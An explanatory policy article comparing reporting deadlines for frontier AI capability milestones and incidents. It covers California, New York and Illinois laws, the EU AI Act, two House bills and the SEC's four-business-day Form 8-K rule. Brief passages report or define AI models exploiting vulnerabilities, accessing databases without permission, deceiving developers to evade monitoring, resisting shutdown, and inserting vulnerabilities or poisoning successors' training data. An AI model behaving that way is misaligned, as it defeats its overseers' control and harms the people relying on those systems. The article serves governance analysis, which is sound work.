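# How many days should AI developers have to report a capability milestone?

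## What is a reporting window for an AI capability?

A reporting window is the time a rule allows between a triggering event and the deadline for reporting it. Airlines and listed companies have been subject to such windows for decades. Some lawmakers and researchers now want them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Several of their proposals would start the window when a model first gains a particular capability, even if nobody outside the company can use the model yet.

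Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model. Its safety framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models, sets a threshold at a model that can do the whole job of a junior AI researcher. On Monday afternoon, a test result shows that the new model has finished most of a set of research tasks that the previous version failed. If the score is right, the model has crossed the threshold, but the tasks might have leaked into the training data, or the grading script might have a bug. Several hundred of the company's engineers have already been using the model for weeks to write training code. Whom must the company tell, and by when?

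AI companies usually have an internal procedure for reporting a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from an earlier policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A report on the model's capabilities went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the model was safely below the threshold. If they chose to go ahead, they shared the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A reporting window applies to the next step, in which the company's leaders report to someone outside it.

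### Thresholds and internal use

The written line is a capability threshold, and a capability milestone is the first time one of the company's models crosses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks in which crossing a threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

The junior-researcher line closely resembles a real one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes a threshold for a model able to take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. In February 2026, the company replaced it with a single higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher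 threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. So a company can define a threshold and still struggle to tell whether a model has crossed it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's plan for a federal law, says that metrics for recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) and for loss of control do not yet exist.

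The engineers' use of the model is internal deployment, which means use inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by task instead, counting any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Models that customers cannot use are the harder case for a reporting window, because outsiders cannot find out for themselves what those models can do. Anthropic's Mythos was such a model for a time. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's own account that staff used it widely in the later stages of its development, with an average fourfold productivity gain.

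### Current and periodic reporting

Periodic reports are due on fixed dates regardless of what has happened, while current reports are due after specific events. American listed companies file a quarterly report and also a short notice within four business days of certain events.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Anthropic has promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and these cover internal models when it judges that they add significant risk beyond that of its public models. If the company in the example files quarterly and filed last Friday, Monday's result can wait almost three months. Results that arrive at random points in the quarter wait about six weeks on average.

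Current reporting is faster than periodic reporting, but it needs a specific event to start the clock. A model that improves slightly with every update may never produce a result that clearly crosses a threshold, even as the small gains add up. That is a good reason to want both kinds of reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, combines quarterly filings on the automation of AI research with an extra filing when something material changes in between. For benchmark scores, Charnock and colleagues suggest a report at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

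### Milestones and incidents

A milestone differs from an incident because it means that the model can do something, not that something has happened. Several US laws and bills use the term "critical safety incident", each with its own definition, for events such as loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that include incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

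There are many incidents to report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, mentions models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed external databases without permission. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that US securities regulators should specify which AI incidents investors should be told about. Its examples include major service outages and errors that a company has to correct for many customers.

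Monday's result would not appear on any of these lists. Nobody has lost data or money, and no outsider will complain. The only evidence is a score on the company's own computers, so a milestone is much easier to keep quiet than an incident. It is also more useful to hear about a milestone early. If the same model breaks into somebody's network on Wednesday, the company will have an incident to report, but it will be too late to prepare for it.

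### The parts of a deadline

A deadline has seven parts besides the number of days people tend to argue about, and several of them can make that number meaningless. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation specifies most of these parts, so it serves as a worked example. The right-hand column supposes that Monday's result counts as a "material change" in the automation of AI research and development.

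| Part | What it settles | Monday's result under the blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the clock | A material change in the automation of AI research |
| Standard of knowledge | How sure the company must be | "Discovery" of the change, with no definition of discovery |
| Length | How long the company has | Four business days, so Friday |
| Recipient | Who gets the report | The federal government, in confidence |
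| Required content | What goes in it | Auditable measures of the gain, and any steps that the company's framework set off |
| Duty to update | What happens when the facts change | The next quarterly filing; protection for good-faith corrections |
| Grounds for delay | When the company may wait longer | None given |
| Penalty | What a breach costs | Penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, never for a truthful disclosure alone |

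Even the blueprint is inconsistent about when the four days start. They run from discovery of the change in its main text, but from the change itself in its summary of the filings. If a model crossed the threshold during training, three weeks before anyone tested it, a report due four days after the change would be overdue before the test. Such gaps are normal because companies test at intervals. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its required evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

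The standard of knowledge that starts the reporting window matters just as much. A company might suspect from a test on Monday that its model has reached a milestone, believe it the following week after repeating the test, and make a formal finding a month later. If the window opens only at the formal finding, the company controls when it opens, and companies have reasons to delay. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, since a crossing would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. One remedy is to separate the duty to report from any duty to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is about a government-led project, recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability lower than the one for unacceptable risk. If Monday's result only required the company to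 send a letter, the company would have less reason to dispute it.

The deadline depends on whether the window is counted in business days or hours. If a result comes in on a Monday afternoon, a report due within four business days is due that Friday. If the result comes in on a Thursday, the report is due the next Wednesday, because the weekend doesn't count. A 72-hour window includes weekends, and for the Monday result it would end on Thursday afternoon.

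Whether a short reporting window is manageable depends on what the first notice must contain and on the duty to update it. The initial notice could be one paragraph that names the model, the test and the score, and describes what might be wrong with the result. If engineers find a bug in the grading script a week later, the company would send a supplemental report withdrawing the claim. This works only if companies are protected when they honestly correct a mistaken notice. Otherwise, their lawyers would sensibly advise them to wait until they were certain.

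The usual reason for allowing a delay is that a report could itself do harm. If Monday's test had been about hacking, attackers might learn from an early public notice what to look for. This worry is much weaker when the report goes in confidence to a government office that can keep it secret. The blueprint lists penalties for lying and for losing records, but none specifically for filing late. A statute would have to add one to make the Friday deadline binding.

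### Where the idea came from

Researchers have called for a deadline since at least June 2024, when one group proposed coordinated disclosure for dual-use capabilities. These capabilities pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as finding exploitable flaws in critical software, though some can help defenders too. The group based its proposal on cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw tell those able to fix it before they tell the public. AI developers and other "finders" would report to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to agencies that could act on them. The researchers interviewed 66 experts, listed the lack of a specified deadline as one of the gaps in existing arrangements, and recommended that a mandatory system include reporting timelines. They cited cyber-incident rules as precedents, with deadlines of 72 hours and, for federal agencies,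 one hour.

They also described a scenario to show what early notice is for. Partway through a training run, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit holes in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this, and agencies use the model to find and patch the holes. A year later, an adversary has a similar model but has little success using it. Although they chose this outcome themselves, the scenario correctly shows that the value of early notice depends on what defenders can do before the ability spreads.

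The other early proposal came in October 2024, after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, still disagreed about the bill when they wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They agreed that the public should know when a lab "first observes" that it has reached a novel and major capability, as measured by the lab's own safety plan. The lab would disclose that it had reached the capability without revealing its methods, and it could stay anonymous if it reported through the federal AI Safety Institute.

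Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the public told because democratic deliberation about AI is impossible if nobody outside the labs knows what the labs are building. The coordinated-disclosure scheme tells defenders first and the public last. The better order probably depends on the capability. News about automated research doesn't help attackers in the way that news of a hacking ability does, but it may spur rival labs to hurry.

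The proposal specifies a trigger, a recipient and some content, but no number of days. Read literally, "first observes" means Monday afternoon, whether or not there was a bug. The proposal also relies on the lab's own plan, which is a weakness because the lab can edit it. Under this kind of rule, Anthropic would have had one fewer milestone to report after it dropped its entry-level researcher threshold.

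### Why not wait for release?

The public release of a model is a convenient trigger for a reporting duty. Companies already test models before releasing them and publish the results in documents called system cards, so a regulator would only need to ask them to add a few pages to these.

But the company in the example might release its model in four months, or never, and its engineers are already using it. Charnock and colleagues list what a misaligned or compromised model could do inside a lab without being released: manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code, or poison the training data of its successors. Americans for Responsible Innovation cover internal use for this reason, and write that there is already evidence of internal models reaching dangerous thresholds before the public has access to them.

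The company also picks the release date. If the report is tied to release, holding a model back postpones the report, and the better a model is at AI research, the more a company may want to keep it to itself. If a missing report can block a release, the company will finish it on time, but quite possibly do it badly in the rush before launch.

One argument for waiting to report is that reports on unreleased models can reveal business plans, such as a new training run. Charnock and colleagues also accept that public disclosures could intensify a race between labs, so they would send sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and give the public only summaries. Another argument is that when progress is slow, a lag of a few months does little damage because the report on the last model is a decent guide to the next one. That argument fails when progress speeds up, and a model that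 can do a researcher's job is a reason to expect faster progress.

So the reporting window has to be able to start while the model is still internal, when the evidence is thinnest. If the company must report on Monday evening, the government gets the earliest possible warning, but also every false alarm caused by a leaked test set or broken grading script. Those false alarms add to the cost of handling reports. The 2024 coordinated-disclosure proposal put the receiving office's budget at about $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, and warned that vague definitions could push companies to over-report for fear of liability. If the company has two months, the report will probably be right, but the engineers will have had two more months with the model.

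## What deadlines do AI laws and bills set?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but these set deadlines for reporting incidents, not for reporting that a model has reached a capability milestone. The European Union comes closer by requiring notice within two weeks for the most capable general-purpose models, though a model can qualify based on the computing power used to train it, without any test result. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would go further and require developers to report certain capabilities within seven days.

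The California Legislature passed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53. New York has the RAISE Act, which a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) rewrote, and Illinois has SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European notice comes from the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the current wording. Companies can also sign the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets its own incident deadlines. The two House bills are the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a blueprint rather than a bill.

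| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | A determination, or a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California |
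| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | State emergency agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, as in California |
| Internal-use summaries under all three state laws | As above | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same state offices |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | A model meets the systemic-risk condition, or it becomes known that it will | Two weeks | European Commission |
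| EU Code of Practice, incidents | Voluntary | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Relevant authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Voluntary | Placing a model on the market | Before the model goes on the market | EU AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill of June 2026 | Knowledge or reasonable belief of a listed incident or capability | 7 days; faster if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce |
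| FRONTIER Act, incidents | House bill of July 2026 | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Commerce Department; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act, internal-use summaries | House bill of July 2026 | The calendar | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Commerce Department |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Proposal | A material change in the automation of AI research | Four business days | Federal government |

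### Incidents in the three states

Of the three states' laws, only California's already applies. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Those duties include publishing a safety framework and hiring an outside auditor every year. The incident section sets no later date, so the 72-hour rule should apply from the start of 2027.

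All three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. The term covers loss of control of a model, and tampering with or theft of its weights, if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Finally, it covers a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

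These thresholds are high. If someone steals the weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Only the deception item can apply before there are any victims, and it comes closest to covering the Monday test result in the earlier example. But it applies only if the model deceived its own developer, so a model that can do a junior researcher's whole job, and does it honestly, falls outside the definition.

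California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York's governor originally proposed the same. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislative leaders negotiated 72 hours instead, while conceding much else. They also extended the requirement to cases where a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. California's rule and the governor's proposal cover only incidents that have definitely occurred. Illinois then adopted 72 hours too.

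From January, California's 15-day deadline will probably matter little to the largest companies, because New York's shorter deadline will apply to any frontier model they develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. A company that discovers an incident on the 1st will have to report it to New York by the 4th, and could send California the same report that day instead of waiting until the 16th.

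Seventy-two hours is less demanding than it sounds because the first report is short. Each state asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and, at least on the standard form, whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but none of the three laws requires it to. This is a strange omission, because the first report is due before the facts are clear.

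The fines for not reporting incidents apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they are small for companies of that size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each one after that. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report incidents, but smaller companies face no civil penalty under these sections if they don't.

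### How a state could learn of a milestone

If the company in the example has an office in San Francisco, California will probably first learn of Monday's result from a quarterly summary. That summary covers "any assessment" the company has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the company has nothing to summarize if it has a score but has not yet turned it into a risk assessment.

California also lets a developer replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing. New York and Illinois use similar language but require the state office to agree to the schedule, and the FRONTIER Act also requires federal agreement. California has no such requirement, so a developer there could move to six-month summaries by sending a letter, and the state would have to argue that six months was unreasonable.

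An employee could alert the government sooner. California and Illinois protect employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The person who ran Monday's test may well be protected and could call that afternoon. But employees have a right to report, not a duty, so no deadline applies, and one good score on research tasks may not amount to such a danger.

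California sets no deadline for reporting that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a company could impose one on itself. The state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess capability thresholds, and violating it can cost them up to $1 million. So if a company promised in its framework to notify the state within ten days of crossing a threshold, the Attorney General could enforce that deadline. The company could later delete the promise, but California would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

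That gap is odd because legislators wrote in the findings of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act that timely incident reports help the government if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the operative sections require incident reports only after harm or deception. Even at a company that follows the law, a capability that emerges without either reaches the state with the next quarterly summary at the earliest, unless an employee reports it or the company releases the model first, by which time each law requires a public report with a summary of the risk assessments.

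New York has the easiest way to add a deadline for reporting capability milestones. Its new office may consider additional reporting requirements that would serve the law's purpose of safety and transparency. The examples in the text are modest, such as providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is explicitly open-ended. The office could plausibly set a capability deadline by rule, without new legislation, though a developer might challenge the rule in court.

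### The European Union's two weeks

Article 52 of the AI Act sets the closest thing to a capability deadline now in force. When a general-purpose model meets the condition for "systemic risk", its provider must notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks. The condition is that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the practical test is whether its training compute passes a threshold. Amendments to the Act in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept the two-week limit.

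The two weeks can start before the condition is met, since a provider must also notify the Commission once "it becomes known" that the model will meet it. This makes sense for computing power, because a company plans a large training run in advance and can calculate when it will pass the threshold. It would make much less sense for Monday's result, because nobody can schedule the day a model will learn to do a junior researcher's job.

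A developer also files this notice only once per model, when the model's status changes. If the company in the example sells in Europe and used enough computing power, it would have notified the Commission long before Monday, perhaps before the model had finished training. Once the model is on the Commission's list, a new ability, even an alarming one, does not require another Article 52 notice.

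Even so, one part of the procedure would suit capability reports well. A provider that thinks its model is an exception can attach its arguments to the notice. If the Commission rejects them, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The Commission already knows about the model by then, so a company gains no time by disputing the classification. Under a similar rule, Monday's company would report the score and explain in the same letter why the test might have leaked into the training data.

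The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For an incident that occurs on March 1 and is resolved on May 1, the first report would be due between March 3 and March 16, and the final report by June 30. This schedule is much fuller than any American state's, and it requires the company to report what it learns later, which an optional amended report does not.

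According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code's reporting deadline applies even when a model is only "reasonably suspected" of having seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. But the deadlines cover harms, from less to more serious, so a test score alone would not start one. A new capability would be described in the Safety and Security Model Report, which the company must send to the AI Office before it places the model on the market. The deadline for that report therefore depends on the release date.

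Signing the Code is optional. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the same overview, the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, including by requesting information or recalling a model. The Act itself requires the Article 52 notice, whether or not a company signs the Code.

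### Seven days for a capability

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Although the bill is named for incidents, three of the items on its list of "reportable activity" are about what a model can do. A developer would have to send the Secretary of Commerce a report within seven calendar days after the date on which it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something on the list has occurred.

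The cyber item covers capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate attacks on important software or infrastructure, at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The weapons item covers models that could give chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive capabilities to people who would not otherwise have them. Both items apply even if nobody has used the capability.

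The bill does not refer to the thresholds in a company's own safety framework, so a developer could not remove a milestone by editing that framework, which Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal would allow. But the bill's terms are vague, and companies will interpret "materially" and "serious" differently until the Commerce Department issues guidelines, which the bill requires within 180 days of enactment.

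The item on AI research requires evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. On a strict reading, this covers only a model that starts doing AI research without anyone asking it to. The model in the example was prompted both by the company, which gave it a set of tasks on Monday, and by the engineers who have used it for weeks to write training code.

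Perhaps the drafters used "unprompted" to mean that a model succeeds without step-by-step coaching, or to exclude ordinary coding assistants. Whatever they intended, a company that didn't want to report could cite the word as a reason not to. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety, so two beliefs are open to dispute before the seven days begin. The cyber and weapons items don't contain "unprompted". Deleting the word would fix the problem it creates, and if it stays, the bill might miss the milestone that most needs an early report.

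The remaining items are closer to ordinary incidents, though much broader than the state definitions:

- The bill covers models that try to evade oversight, deceive their operators or resist shutdown. It exempts behavior that appears only because a test was designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and would not be expected to behave similarly there.
- It covers theft of weights, and attempts with a credible chance of success, whether or not anyone gets hurt.
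- It covers near misses, where only luck or somebody else's action prevented serious harm.
- The Secretary can add other capabilities or incidents by rulemaking, which offers a second way to repair the research item.

The exemption for behavior in tests does not cover capabilities. This is sensible, because companies usually discover capabilities by testing.

#### First crossing or every model?

Moran's bill doesn't limit the reporting duty to the first time a developer's model reaches a given level. Suppose a company reports in March that its model can find and exploit flaws in industrial control software, and in June it finishes a successor that is slightly better at this. The company knows the successor is a separate covered model with a listed capability, so a new seven-day reporting period begins.

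The phrase "has occurred" supports a narrower reading. The deadline runs from the belief that reportable activity "has occurred", which describes a theft or the first crossing of a threshold better than an ability a model continues to have. A lawyer could argue that a capability occurs once, when it first appears. But the same sentence ties the activity to "a covered model", so even this argument would probably reduce the requirement only to one report per model, not one for the whole company.

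The bill could produce a great many of these reports because of how it selects models. The Secretary would set the thresholds for coverage, giving particular weight to whether a model has the listed capabilities or presents a significant risk of the listed activity. If the Secretary set them well, developers of most covered models would have something to report from the day the models qualified. The reports would then serve more as a list of dangerous models than as a warning of new dangers. Such a list would still be useful, since a second company's model may be cheaper or less well guarded, but an official who reads dozens of reports a year may not notice when one describes something new.

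The bill tells the Secretary to minimize unnecessary duplication in the reporting rules as far as practicable. Commerce could use that instruction to require a full report at the first crossing of a milestone or a clear increase in ability, and a line or two for later models at the same level. It would be safer for Congress to write this into the bill, because a company could otherwise decide for itself that its report was a duplicate.

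Commerce's regulations would also need to designate a whole class of models, such as every model above a certain level of computing power. A covered model is one that the Secretary has designated. If that meant naming individual models, an unreleased model would not be covered until the government knew about it, and the report is supposed to be how the government finds out.

#### What happens before and after the seventh day

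Seven days is the maximum, and the Secretary could require initial reports sooner. The Secretary would also have to require "expedited reporting" for any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, though the bill sets no number of hours for this. The report would need a "detailed description", but a later clause requires particulars only to the extent that the developer knows them when it files. These include the date of discovery, which would let the government check whether the developer met the deadline.

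Companies would file supplemental reports as material information became available, again with no set interval, so a company could correct or withdraw a mistaken first report. The Secretary's rules would have to allow for reports made while the facts are still incomplete. The Secretary would also have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

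Moran's bill is also meant to make honest reporting less risky for developers. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. These protections partly separate a duty to report from a duty to stop.

However, the exceptions are wide. Agencies may still use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The three capability items all describe such risks, so a determined official could use the exception to justify almost any restriction, and a cautious company would expect this. Anyone could also sue over the underlying conduct using independently obtained evidence. Still, a company that reports would be better protected than under the state laws, which exempt incident reports from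 public-records requests but do not bar the state from acting on what it learns.

A company that files late could be fined up to $2 million a day, because each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offense. The maximum for a report that arrives 30 days late would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single reporting violation in California. The Secretary would have to consider good-faith efforts to comply, so a company that was honestly rerunning its tests is unlikely to face the maximum. A company that hid a result for six months could be fined more than $360 million.

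### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Moran's bill. It is a far larger bill, with frameworks, audits, licensed outside verifiers and emergency orders, but it gives developers no deadline for reporting a capability alone. Either bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Obernolte's bill would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York and Illinois do, counted from when the developer has facts to support a reasonable belief that one occurred. It uses their term "critical safety incident" but drops their requirement that somebody be hurt, so theft of weights or loss of control counts by itself. The fine is up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use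 every three months. Monday's result would go into the next summary, as in California.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess how well they control catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The verifier would report at least every six months. Between reports, it would have seven days to tell the government if "emergent model capabilities" or other new information meant that an earlier favorable finding no longer held.

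This would not work as a seven-day capability deadline, because the seven days start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, and nothing in the verification rules requires the company to tell the verifier about Monday's score. The company has to provide timely access "upon request", so the verifier must know to ask. The verifier is also judging whether the company's safeguards are still adequate, so if a model crossed a serious threshold inside a well-defended company, the verifier could correctly conclude that it had nothing to report.

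Once the verifier reports, the schedule is slow. The company has seven days to describe its response to the verifier, which then has seven days to give its opinion. The company's submission to the government is due 21 days after it received the report. If the verifier took its full seven days to write the report, that deadline falls four weeks after the verifier first concluded that something was wrong. But the verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then order the company to suspend the model, even for internal use.

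The bills would fit together reasonably well, since Congress could take the 72-hour deadline for incidents from Obernolte's bill and the seven-day deadline for capabilities from Moran's. It would need to reconcile the overlap, because a report of stolen weights would otherwise be due in three days under one law and seven under the other. The deadline Congress chooses for incidents could also affect how state laws apply. New York may let a developer satisfy its incident rule by following a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter. Obernolte's 72 hours could meet that test, but Moran's seven days probably could not. Illinois adds the condition that the federal rule must require independent audits.

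### Four business days for AI research

Neither House bill offers a dependable deadline for reporting the automation of AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation treats this automation as the one capability that deserves its own reporting program. The group argues that disclosure should be set up before the automation has gone far, because automated research can speed up every other risk and human oversight declines as the automation grows. It adds that companies hold the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development and have reasons to keep it private.

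The blueprint's four-business-day deadline would apply to a "material" change between quarterly filings, but it never defines "material." The best clue is the measures companies would report, which are the share of their computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person examines. Estimates such as researcher hours saved would only supplement these. If autonomous work rose from 20 to 35 percent of a company's research computing in a month, that would surely be material. A rise from 20 to 23 percent is harder to judge, and a company that had to decide within four business days would want the rule to set a numerical threshold.

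These measures also differ slightly from Monday's result because they show how much of the research AI is doing, while the test showed how much it could do. If a company found that its model could replace a junior researcher and took two months to reorganize its teams around it, the computing share would barely move at first. Reports under the blueprint are supposed to include any steps in the company's safety framework that the change triggered, so threshold crossings were presumably meant to count too, but the definition would have to make that explicit.

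The four-day deadline is provisional. The blueprint would put the broad categories of disclosure into the statute and leave measurement rules and filing deadlines to the regulator, so an agency could extend the deadline from four days to ten without a vote in Congress. That flexibility is useful while nobody knows how long a good filing takes, but it also gives companies a second chance to lobby for more time.

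For other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the blueprint sets no number of days. Each developer's framework would have to state when the company notifies federal authorities, and the regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Developers would have to report safety incidents "promptly". A company could therefore have four business days to disclose a jump in automated research but set its own deadline for reporting a model that can help build a weapon, unless the federal standards fixed one.

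According to the blueprint, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published plans for federal legislation, and the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Delaying a release can give officials time to examine a model before customers get it, but it does not restrict internal use before then. A company that does not know the criteria also cannot tell which results the government would want to hear about early. Americans for Responsible Innovation based its proposal on securities law, adapting the quarterly reports that listed companies file and the short notice, called Form 8-K, that they file in between.

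## How does the four-business-day securities rule work?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, decides which events American public companies must report on Form 8-K. These include signing a major contract, going bankrupt, changing auditors and losing a chief executive. A company usually has four business days to file the form, which goes into a public database, so investors and the agency find out at the same time.

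No item on Form 8-K specifically requires a listed company to report within four business days that it has reached an AI capability. Companies can report other news under Item 8.01, but that item is voluntary and has no deadline.

### Counting the days

The count starts on the first business day after the event and skips weekends, so the number of calendar days allowed depends on which day of the week the event occurs.

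| Day of the event | Form due | Calendar days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Friday | 4 |
| Tuesday | Monday | 6 |
| Wednesday | Tuesday | 6 |
| Thursday | Wednesday | 6 |
| Friday | Thursday | 6 |
| Saturday | Thursday | 5 |
| Sunday | Thursday | 4 |

Four business days usually means six calendar days, and a public holiday can make it seven. This suits companies whose lawyers have weekends off, but it suits an AI project less well because an internal model can keep writing training code through the weekend.

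### Why four?

Until 2004, companies had to report only nine kinds of event, within either five business days or 15 calendar days depending on the event. They could hold most other news until the next quarterly report. In June 2002, the SEC proposed expanding the list to 22 events and cutting the deadline to two business days. Under the proposal, a company could get two more days by filing another form saying it would be late. Six weeks later, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required public companies to disclose material changes in their finances or operations "on a rapid and current basis."

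The SEC received about 85 letters on its proposal. Some writers accepted two days, and others wanted as many as ten. The New York State Bar Association thought two days might be reasonable for large acquisitions, though hard on some companies. The American Bar Association asked for five days and wanted companies to report the more subjective events only once a quarter.

The SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004), which adopted the final rule, set the deadline at four business days with no extension. The agency explained briefly that four days addressed complaints about the time allowed, and that dropping the extension made filing simpler. The deadline looks like a compromise, since it equals the two days originally proposed plus the two-day extension, without the extra form the extension required.

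The SEC reviewed about 68,000 past filings and found that companies had filed roughly 74 percent of them within four business days of the event, even though the old deadlines were longer. This is decent evidence that four days was feasible for the old list of events, but weaker evidence for the new list, which included events that are harder to assess. The agency also didn't check whether companies had reported the right date for each event, so a filing that misdated a contract by a week could have been wrongly counted as made within four days.

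In an earlier count, most filings arrived within two calendar days. The SEC accepted that some events took longer to report, but it preferred a single deadline to a complicated set of them. It also refused to give small companies more time, because their investors need prompt news too. The SEC therefore did not base the four days on how long any particular kind of event takes to understand.

The argument for speed was that when a company delays reporting important news, people trade at the wrong price and insiders have longer to profit. The SEC weighed this against an estimated cost of $44 million a year, with 11,800 companies each filing about five more forms and spending about five hours on each, or roughly $750 per form. A capability notice might cost just as little to write, but finding out whether the model can really do what its score suggests could cost far more, and the SEC's estimate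 doesn't include any comparable work.

### Events that need a judgment

The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) distinguishes between events that trigger Form 8-K automatically, such as bankruptcy, and events that companies report only if they judge them to be material. The automatic ones are easy to date because a contract has a signature and a bankruptcy has a court order, so the company mostly needs the four business days to write the form and have its lawyers check it.

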